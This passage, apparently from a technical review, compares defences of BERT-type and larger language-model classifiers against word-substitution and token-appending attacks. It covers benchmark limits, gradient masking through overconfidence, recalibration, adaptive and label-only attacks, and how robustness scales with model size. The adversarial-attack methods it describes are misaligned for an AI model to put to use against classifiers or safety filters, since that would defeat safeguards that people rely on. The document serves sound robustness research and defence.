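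- The attack can change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review, or about 13 and 21 words on average. This favours the defender, since most of the original attacks have no such limit.
- The number of queries can't exceed 50 times the number of words, or 2,200 for an average news item. Greedy attacks like TextFooler rarely need that many, but population searches do. Li and colleagues left out the genetic and particle swarm attacks after both did poorly under this limit.

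Li and colleagues set the limits on substitutes and changed words based on how an undefended BERT behaved. A defended model may take more changes to fool, so limits that barely hinder an attack on ordinary BERT could still protect a defended one.

Defenders also had to follow two rules. Methods that rely on synonyms had to build their own synonym lists from ordinary GloVe embeddings, while the attacker used counter-fitted ones. Methods that classify many randomly altered copies of a text, such as SAFER and RanMASK, had to average the copies' logits instead of counting votes.

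### FreeLB++ came first, but not against every attack

The table gives accuracy under attack for nine of the defences. InfoBERT adds a term to the training loss that limits irrelevant detail in the model's vectors.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, AG News | TextFooler, AG News | BERT-Attack, AG News | TextFooler, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
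| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 19.2% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ led by almost 13 points on AG News under TextFooler and lost no clean accuracy, but the attack still cut its accuracy to about half.

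Against BERT-Attack on AG News, six of the other ten defences, including ordinary FreeLB, did better than FreeLB++. RanMASK did best, at 49.5%, but lost nearly three points of clean accuracy. On IMDB, FreeLB++ came first under all three attacks, but its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack was only 1.4 points (39.9% against 38.5%), which could be due to chance with 1,000 texts.

Augmentation came second under TextFooler on AG News, but the defender has to know which attack to use when generating training examples. It also did little for the long reviews in IMDB, where accuracy under BERT-Attack was 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for undefended BERT.

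### What FreeLB++ changes

FreeLB++ drops FreeLB's norm limit on the perturbation and takes more gradient steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The steps themselves then bound the perturbation. If each has length $\alpha$ and the search starts from zero, the perturbation after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\|\delta_t\| \leq t\alpha$$

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the perturbation limit separately on AG News. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a limit of 0.01, 36.1% with a limit of 0.1 and 45.8% with a limit of 1. Removing the limit also gave 45.8%, because the steps never made the perturbation as large as 1.

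When the limit on the search region was removed, FreeLB fell from 43.6% to 42.5% under BERT-Attack, while PGD rose from 31.5% to 45.3%. The two final results are similar, and perhaps they are about as much as this kind of training can achieve against BERT-Attack.

More steps help only up to a point. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack at 30, and each fell with further steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed text eventually becomes too unlike the original. In the earlier example with invented embeddings, any limit that let "film" reach "movie" also let it reach "flop". The label stays "positive", so a search that goes too far trains the model on something close to a wrong label.

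### Shared synonyms and counted votes

Li and colleagues then relaxed their two rules for defenders, one at a time. The figures are accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

| Defence | Benchmark rules | Defender knows the attacker's synonyms | Votes instead of averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | – |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | – |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | – | 68.6% |
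| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | – | 47.9% |

The three methods scored 11 to 16 points higher when the defender knew the attacker's synonyms, as was often the case in earlier papers on these methods. Even with this help, none of them matched FreeLB++.

Although the defender and attacker used separate synonym lists, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. An attacker with a less similar list might do more damage than the attacks in the benchmark.

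Counting votes had a much larger effect, and would have put SAFER 27 points ahead of FreeLB++, mostly because votes give the attack less information than averaged logits do. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 copies of a news item "sports", and swapping one word lowers the average probability of "sports" from 95% to 80%. The drop shows up in the averaged logits, so the attack keeps the swap and adds others. If the attack is given only the vote, which is still 100 to 0, the swap appears to have no effect and the attack discards it.

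The clearest case is RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden, which scored 21.5% with averaged logits, hardly better than undefended BERT, but 68.6% with votes. Hiding about two words in a news item can't have made the classifier that much better at classifying altered texts. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaged logits for testing a new defence, although they expect voting to help in practice.

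### Why scores from different papers don't mix

SAFER's reported accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB varies widely. It was 39.5% in the benchmark. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, measured 88.1%, while *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists 9.5%. Undefended BERT scored 12.4% in the tests by Bao and colleagues and 10.3% in the benchmark, so the attack was about equally strong against an ordinary model. Shared synonyms and how the copies were combined could both have contributed to SAFER's much higher score in the tests by Bao and colleagues.

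The number of substitutes an attack can try also affects the results. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), FreeLB kept 30.2% accuracy on IMDB when TextFooler could try 12 substitutes per word, and 7.3% when it could try 50. The same table lists FreeLB++ at 45.3% with 50 substitutes, exactly its figure in the benchmark. But FreeLB scored 29.4% in the benchmark with 50 substitutes, so the two tests must have differed in other ways. FreeLB++ appears 38 points better than FreeLB in the paper's table, but the gap was 16 points in the benchmark, where both were tested under the same rules.

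*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* has a similar problem. It compares its own 90.6% on IMDB with 45.3% for FreeLB++, and most of its other baseline figures also match the benchmark's. But it tested its own method with TextFooler's default settings, without the 10% limit on changed words. This difference doesn't necessarily favour the new method, but the two figures shouldn't be ranked together.

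Results also vary by chance between training runs. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) trained each defence several times and found a standard deviation of 8.6 points for FreeLB on IMDB and 13.2 points for InfoBERT on AG News. With a standard deviation of 13 points, two runs of the same method can easily differ by 15 or 20 points. The benchmark gives a single figure per defence, so the order of the methods between 28% and 39% is weak evidence about which is better.

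### Did the ranking survive?

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the comparison under the benchmark's limits and averaged the results over five random seeds. It added newer defences, including two that act at prediction time. RSMI adds noise to the model's internal vectors and masks some words, while ATINTER has a language model rewrite the text before classification. The paper also added a third dataset, QNLI, in which the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question.

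| Defence | TextFooler, AG News | BERT-Attack, AG News | TextFooler, IMDB | TextFooler, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 10.2% | 27.1% | 7.7% | 21.5% |
| InfoBERT | 35.5% | 42.6% | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7% | 44.6% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| RSMI | 52.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 35.2% |
| ATINTER | 68.0% | 81.0% | 25.0% | 43.0% |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 84.5% | 84.6% | 82.1% | 66.7% |

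FreeLB++ scored within about three points of its 2021 results on both original datasets, so its gain was not due to chance. It no longer leads, because DiffuseDef beat every other method on all three datasets. ATINTER also beat FreeLB++ on AG News, and RSMI beat it on IMDB, but neither beat it on all three.

DiffuseDef starts from a classifier that has already had adversarial training. It freezes that classifier and trains one extra layer to recognise random noise in the vectors that BERT produces for a text. During this training, it mixes a clean vector $h$ with noise $\epsilon$,

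$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that a higher $t$ means more noise. The layer learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $h_t$. To classify a new text, DiffuseDef makes ten noisy copies of its vectors, removes the predicted noise from each in five steps, averages the results and passes the average to the classifier. The hope is that removing noise also removes some of the attacker's changes.

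Most of the gain comes from these steps at prediction time. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 84.5% to 64.2% without the ten copies, to 57.1% without the noise removal, and only to 80.3% without the adversarial training. The extra steps multiply the computation per prediction by almost six, while SAFER and RanMASK multiply it by ten with the same number of copies. FreeLB++ needs no extra computation at prediction time, but its training takes about ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

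DiffuseDef is less robust against an attacker who can see the model's gradients, but it is still much more robust than FreeLB++. Under the white-box attack T-PGD, DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ kept 59.4% accuracy on AG News, while FreeLB++ alone kept 19.6%. Under SemAttack, another white-box attack, they kept 28.2% and 3.4% on IMDB.

Adding random noise at prediction time also helped in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023). It raised a FreeLB model's accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB, and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point. Li, Zhou and colleagues explain that the noise makes the model's scores uncertain, so an attack has more difficulty finding the words that matter to the prediction. Part of the gain may therefore resemble the gain from counting votes.

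An attacker who knew about the noise could average it out over repeated queries, as with the random synonyms of Hauser and colleagues. With white-box access, the attacker could also compute gradients through the noise-removal steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey from June 2026, reports that nobody had published an attack designed to break DiffuseDef or *MaskPure* in this way, although researchers had published one against a similar defence for image classifiers. DiffuseDef performs best in the comparisons run under the benchmark's limits, but those comparisons used only attacks that were not designed for it.

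### A different leader on short texts

Wang and Lin (2025) built a broader benchmark in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, with seven existing defences, a variant of their own and six datasets, none of them from the 2021 comparison. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings, which don't include the 2021 limits on changed words, and attacked every text in the test sets. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on four of the datasets. MRPC is a dataset of sentence pairs for paraphrase detection, and SciTail is an inference dataset about science.

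| Training method | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| High temperature | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| High temperature, adjusted for each text | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain. High-temperature training divides the logits by 10 during training, which leads the model to produce larger ones. High-temperature training led by a wide margin on three of the four datasets and increased training time by only about a tenth, while FreeLB more than doubled it.

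FreeLB barely improved on ordinary training for film reviews. Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++ under that name, but their FreeLB settings were in effect FreeLB++ with five steps instead of 10 or 30. They allowed a perturbation of length 1, but it started at length 0.05 and took five steps of 0.03, so it could never exceed 0.2 and the limit had no effect. More steps might have helped, but the test was also harder because the texts were short and the attacker could change any number of words.

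The last row of the table is Wang and Lin's own method, which adds half the entropy of the model's prediction to the temperature. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to explain a gain of one to three points.

The lead of high-temperature training is also in doubt. Raina, Tan and colleagues, who proposed the method, found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that it makes a model's probabilities so extreme that attacks can't search effectively. With a temperature of 200, DeBERTa kept 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes. When they rescaled the probabilities before the attack, accuracy fell to 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained at the usual temperature. With the full AG News training set, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy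 after rescaling from 29.5% to 23.5%. Wang and Lin describe no such rescaling, so their benchmark can't show how much of the 30-point lead would remain after it.

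## When is a reported gain produced by the test itself?

The doubt about high-temperature training applies to many other defences. Most attacks look for adversarial examples by following a signal from the model, such as a gradient or a drop in confidence. A defence can weaken that signal without removing any adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack then rises because the search fails, but an attacker with a better search could still fool the model.

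Researchers working on images ran into this problem first. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they used operations with no useful gradient, added randomness, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each case broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

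Raina and colleagues found that text classifiers can have the same fault, and that extreme confidence is enough to cause it.

### How extreme confidence hides progress

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are correct. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes the confidence:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

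A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label never changes.

Suppose that an attack on a two-label classifier gradually lowers the correct label's logit while the other stays at zero.

| Logits | Confidence in the correct label, $T = 1$ | Confidence in the correct label, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.9999999999999 |
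| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.999999998 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The label flips at the same point at both temperatures. At temperature 1, one step lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, a drop the attack can use to measure its progress. At temperature 0.1, the same step lowers the confidence by less than 0.0001.

An attack that only compares probabilities could use such tiny differences if it received them exactly. But most models compute in a 32-bit format, in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. The first two values in the last column both round to exactly 1, so the attack cannot rank them.

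Raina and colleagues tested whether sharpening disrupts TextFooler's ranking of words. On Rotten Tomatoes, the average correlation between the rankings before and after sharpening was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order, and they describe the signal as noisy. With two labels, though, changing the temperature can't reorder exact probabilities, so rounding probably explains most of the effect on TextFooler.

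### Sharpened outputs and DDi-AT

Raina and colleagues then measured how much sharpening appears to improve robustness. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes and compared the ordinary model with a sharpened copy and with several adversarially trained models. The last column gives each model's accuracy after they recalibrated it for the attack.

| Model | Average confidence, unaltered texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
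|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| The same model, outputs sharpened | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Sharpening alone tripled accuracy under attack, although the sharpened model gives every text the same label as the original and is therefore fooled by the same texts. The effect was larger on AG News, where sharpening raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

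DDi-AT is a more serious method. Fabian Latorre and colleagues proposed the underlying idea, Danskin's descent direction, for image classifiers in 2023. Because an update on one worst-case perturbation can make another more harmful, DDi-AT finds several perturbations and looks for an update that lowers the loss on all of them. If $g_1, \dots, g_M$ are the gradients of the loss for $M$ perturbations, it picks the shortest mixture:

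$$\gamma = \sum_m \alpha_m g_m, \qquad \alpha_m \geq 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1$$

Suppose two losses have gradients $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. A step against $g_1$ alone would raise the second loss. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is about (0.18, 0.71), and a small step against it lowers both losses equally.

DDi-AT then rescales this vector to length 1, and this step caused the overconfidence. Without it, DDi-AT's average confidence fell to 97.0%. When Raina and colleagues added the rescaling to ordinary training, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2% with no adversarial examples in the training data. The likely reason is that a batch the model already classifies well normally produces a small gradient, but rescaling gives that batch as much weight as any other, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

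Some gains from adversarial training remain after recalibration. The version of DDi-AT in the table takes three gradient steps to find each perturbation. With five steps, its accuracy under PWWS was 31.1% after recalibration, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary model. PGD and FreeLB without normalised gradients kept their scores after recalibration, but their gains under TextFooler were only about two points.

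### What a higher training temperature adds

High-temperature training divides the logits by a temperature only during training. To give a correct label 95% probability at a training temperature of 10, the network needs a gap of about 29 between two logits. At test time, without the division, that gap gives a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The method therefore produces overconfident models, even though it softens the probabilities during training.

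Some of the gain may still be real. The next table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Usual temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8% | 26.8% (T = 200) |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 5.4% | 9.2% (T = 10) |
| QNLI | 20.7% | 23.5% (T = 50) |
| MRPC | 38.8% | 43.9% (T = 10) |
| Emotions in tweets | 6.5% | 6.4% (T = 20) |
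| AG News, all training texts | 29.5% | 23.5% (T = 20) |
| AG News, 10,000 training texts | 32.3% | 38.3% (T = 20) |

The table overstates the method's benefit, because several of these temperatures are the best of those tried. On MRPC, for example, a temperature of 50 lowered accuracy to 31.9%. Raina and colleagues can't yet explain why the method helps with part of the AG News data but hurts with the full dataset.

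Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training makes the model harder to attack because it pushes the logits further apart, so an attacker has to move them further. But a wide gap alone isn't evidence of robustness. Multiplying all the logits by ten widens every gap tenfold, but each word swap then also moves the logits ten times as far, so no label changes. To become more robust, the network would have to widen the gap by more than it increases the effect of a swap. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

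These results also suggest that much of the lead in the 2025 benchmark might not survive recalibration. For DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, Wang and Lin report that training at a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%. Raina and colleagues used the same temperature and measured a rise from 18.8% to 23.2% after recalibration. The experiments aren't identical, since the accuracy of the two ordinary models differs by almost nine points, but a gain of 38 points is hard to reconcile with a gain of about four.

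### Recalibrating before the attack

Recalibration catches gains that come only from the scale of the model's confidence. The tester takes a set of labelled texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and finds the temperature that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

The tester then divides the logits by this temperature, attacks the rescaled model, and gives the resulting texts to the original model. Raina and colleagues recommend this procedure as a minimum for every robustness test because it needs only ordinary texts and little computation.

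Recalibration can fail when a model has too little confidence instead of too much. Raina and colleagues flattened DeBERTa's outputs until its average confidence was 50.00007%, which raised accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack from 20.1% to 32.2%. Recalibration left the confidence almost unchanged and the accuracy at 31.5%. When they instead searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug lowered accuracy most on validation texts, accuracy fell to 22.0%. This search takes much longer than recalibration because it repeats the attack at each temperature.

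Recalibration also requires the logits. Someone attacking a public service may receive only rounded probabilities, and can't recover the logits from a value of exactly 1. Adversarial examples made for another model are a poor substitute for attacking the recalibrated model directly. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on texts that TextFooler had produced against the ordinary model, its accuracy was still 52.5%. Overconfidence can therefore obstruct an attacker who relies on TextFooler, but this does not show that the model is robust.

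*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) checked calibration directly and found that robustness training left safety classifiers about as well calibrated as temperature scaling did. In image classification, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that high training temperatures bring "enormous robustness" against gradient-based attacks. Extreme confidence disrupts those attacks, so this result alone can't show that the adversarial examples are gone.

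### Attacks designed for the defence

Recalibration won't reveal a signal hidden in some other way, for instance by random noise. For that, the tester needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised image defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws $t$ of the defence's transformation, since

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$$

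A black-box attacker can likewise submit each candidate text repeatedly and average the scores. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.005, small enough to make a drop of 0.01 visible.

The query limits in standard tests can prevent an attacker from averaging out the noise in a randomised defence. The 2021 benchmark allowed about 2,200 queries for an average news item, and TextFooler needed 317 against an undefended BERT. An attacker could therefore repeat each query only about seven times, and averaging the results would reduce the noise by a factor of 2.6. The strong results of DiffuseDef and other randomised defences may depend partly on this limit.

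Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A looser limit on the perturbation doesn't increase the attack's success.

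The third sign is easy to adapt to text. If an attack may replace every word with any other word and the classifier still keeps half its accuracy, the attack's search is failing. But a defence that shows none of these signs may still obscure its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might not cover every case.

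Programs that detect altered texts need adaptive tests too. Their developers usually assume that an attacker wants the classifier to make a mistake. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters texts to make the detector unreliable while keeping the classifier at least as accurate as before. People then have to decide whether to trust the detector or the classifier. A simple countermeasure based on the classifier's confidence restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%, but an attacker who knew about it could try to manipulate that confidence as well.

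An existing attack can be enough to show that a defence makes a model more vulnerable. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tested detectors of machine-written text with 16 kinds of alteration and attack. The A2T attack succeeded 45.5% of the time against an undefended detector and 54.6% of the time against one trained with TAVAT, a form of embedding-space adversarial training. Yet in Wang and Lin's benchmark, TAVAT had raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 6.6% to 10.7%.

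### Query budgets and label-only attacks

A defence may slow an attack without stopping it, but the two look the same when the query budget is small. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied the budget in attacks on an undefended BERT, using 500 texts from each dataset. They compared TextFooler with five attacks that use only the predicted label. The table gives attack success rates at three budgets.

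| Dataset | Queries allowed | TextFooler | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 50 / 100 / 150 | 14% / 52% / 73% | 91% / 94% / 95% |
| AG News | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16% / 36% / 56% | 78% / 86% / 88% |
| Yelp | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32% / 63% / 80% | 97% / 99% / 100% |
| IMDB | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40% / 66% / 75% | 87% / 89% / 93% |

On Rotten Tomatoes, tripling the query budget raised TextFooler's success rate from 14% to 73%. A defence that tripled the number of queries the attack needs could look excellent at 50 queries and still fail at a few hundred. But a larger budget doesn't help if the attack has no signal to follow. TextFooler stops once it has tried replacing each word, even if it has queries left.

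Label-only attacks can be used to detect defences that merely hide the scores. The sharpened DeBERTa gives the same labels as the ordinary one, so a label-only attack would work equally well against both. For the same reason, these attacks are also a useful check on defences that count votes, although a randomised defence's predictions may vary between queries.

All five label-only attacks have the same success rates in the table because they all start with the random swaps and restored words of the label-only attack described earlier. The new attack, LBA, improves the result by sampling. It picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym. It is more likely to accept the proposal if changes at that position have often flipped the label and if the new text is fluent and similar to the original. It queries the classifier only about accepted proposals. With 50 queries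 on Rotten Tomatoes, LBA's texts differed from the originals in 14% of their words, compared with 22% to 31% for the other four.

The comparison with TextFooler isn't entirely fair, because TextFooler rejects candidates below a similarity threshold, while the label-only attacks begin with whatever synonyms flip the label. Their high success rates show that they can find errors without scores, but not that they are better attacks under equal constraints. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) reports a word-swapping attack that is effective against large language models used as classifiers and doesn't need access to their probabilities.

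### Training runs and test texts

Hidden signals can greatly increase the chance variation between training runs. For a version of DDi-AT with five perturbations per text, Raina and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 50.6% under PWWS, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points between runs. After recalibration, the average was 28.1% and the standard deviation was 2.1 points. Most of the original variation probably came from differences in how overconfident the model became in each run. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore have reported anything from a modest gain to a very large one.

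Testing on too few texts causes a different error. If accuracy under attack is near 50%, chance alone can move the measured figure by about 14 percentage points in either direction with 50 texts, 10 with 100, and 3 with 1,000. Wang and Lin therefore argue for attacking the entire test set. *Evasion Attacks*, which tried preset edits on a few spam messages, also recommends testing many messages and reporting summary statistics.

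More test texts can't replace more training runs. Wang and Lin report one figure per method. With BERT, their adjusted temperature method scored less than three points above the fixed temperature on the full Rotten Tomatoes test set, which has only 1,066 texts. The choice of texts alone gives that difference a standard error of about two points, and any variation between training runs would add to it. The experiment therefore can't establish that the adjustment helps.

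### Valid adversarial examples

A test can also make a classifier look weaker than it is if the attack changes the correct label. Guo and colleagues checked for this by asking ten volunteers to label the sentiment of 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. On Rotten Tomatoes, the volunteers gave LBA's texts their original label 70.4% of the time. If that share holds for all of LBA's successful attacks, its success rate at 100 queries falls from 94% to about 66%.

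The correction can also separate attacks that otherwise look equal. On IMDB, LBA and an older label-only attack, HLA, both succeeded on 88.8% of reviews within 700 queries. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's texts but only 64.4% of HLA's, so the corrected success rates are about 80% and 57%. These estimates are rough because, with 50 texts, the volunteers' percentages could easily be off by ten points. People also disagree about some unaltered reviews, so a fair test would have the volunteers label the originals too.

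Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, which makes it practical to check far more texts. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's Rotten Tomatoes texts, produced with the smaller budget of 50 queries, and to 91.5% of the unaltered ones. But a language model may misclassify a text because of the same altered words that misled the classifier, and a real adversarial example would then be counted as invalid. A sample of human labels is still needed to estimate how often that happens.

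## Do larger models help, and do gains carry over to new attacks?

Most of the experiments so far used BERT or models of a similar size, while large language models can have hundreds of times as many parameters. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary text, but they aren't necessarily harder to fool.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models of very different sizes on the same tasks. They turned language models into classifiers by replacing the final layer and fine-tuning on 20,000 examples per task. The Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all pre-trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models, which are newer and more capable, range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

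The table gives the lowest clean accuracy of the smallest and largest models in each family.

| Task | Question | Pythia, smallest / largest | Qwen2.5, smallest / largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% / 99.0% | 99.5% / 99.5% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% / 95.5% | 95.0% / 96.5% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the AI assistant more helpful? | 60.9% / 60.9% | 67.0% / 71.0% |
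| Harmless | In which is it more harmless? | 59.4% / 68.8% | 66.8% / 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Are two passwords the same? | 99.5% / 99.5% | – |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% / 96.0% | – |

The attacks add a short string of tokens, chosen at random or by search, to the text. The original words stay in place, so the correct label rarely changes. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample of texts from the first four tasks. In the last two tasks, the model is instructed to ignore anything after the second password or word. The experiment therefore avoids most of the doubts about meaning that affect word-swapping attacks. However, the added strings often look like gibberish, and a reader would notice them.

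### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, the search's success rate fell as Pythia models got larger, from almost 100% of reviews against the smallest model to less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength.

Size also had an uneven effect in Qwen2.5, where it seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and had no clear benefit on Helpful. Howe and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker partly because these models cover a narrower range of sizes. They also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pre-training set contributes, since larger models generated much of it.

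The effect of a longer search was more regular. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation the attacker spends, the trend lines that Howe and colleagues fitted have the form

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, task and attack. When success is rare, $\rho$ is roughly proportional to $\kappa^a$. With an invented value of $a = 0.5$, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time would need four times the computation to succeed about 2% of the time.

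Each search step runs the model, so a step takes more compute against a larger model. Larger Pythia models also took more steps to fool, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number of steps.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then put the classifiers through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. The first round used 200 attacked texts and 800 originals. From the fourth round on, they used 800 attacked texts and 200 originals, favouring attacked texts that were recent or had a high loss. They also lengthened the attack's search from round to round, because a short search soon stopped finding errors.

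On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, after only 1,000 new attacked examples. Further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation. The computation required to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many as the smallest. One round on the largest model therefore takes about as much computation as 1,500 rounds on the smallest, which trained for only 60.

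The larger models' advantage seems to come mainly from their greater robustness before adversarial training. Where they started out more robust, they stayed ahead during training but did not increase their lead.

### Which gains carried over?

Because a defender rarely knows which attack will come next, Howe and colleagues tested the adversarially trained models on attacks that differed from the one used in training. The table summarises the results for Pythia.

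| Training attack | Test attack | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong search, tokens at the end | Weaker search, tokens at the end | More robust | More robust |
| Random tokens at the end | Strong search, tokens at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% | Smaller gain |
| Strong search, tokens at the end | Strong search, tokens 90% of the way through | Slow gain, or none after a while | Most of the gain carried over |
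| Strong search, tokens at the end | Strong search, tokens at the start | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |

The search still fooled the smaller models on most texts, despite their gain from random tokens. Howe and colleagues suspect that these models improved by learning something simple about unexpected endings, which the larger models had already learned.

The position of the tokens had a larger effect. Adversarial training may have taught the models to ignore odd text near the end but not elsewhere. Larger models did better when the tokens moved a little, but no model was reliably robust when they moved to the front. The front-position test used only one training run per model because it required a lot of compute, so its details are uncertain. Training on tokens in many positions might fix this weakness, but an attacker could still try another kind of change.

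Results for detectors of machine-written text also differ by type of change. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes an adversarially trained detector based on ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model. The detector handled simple character edits well, but with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it caught only about 51% of paraphrased machine-written texts. Either the training did not carry over to paraphrases, or detecting paraphrases is hard to learn even with examples.

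### The balance of computation between attacker and defender

Howe and colleagues also compared how fast the two sides' costs grow. They plotted the computation spent on adversarial training, $D$, against the computation an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time, $A$. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means that

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

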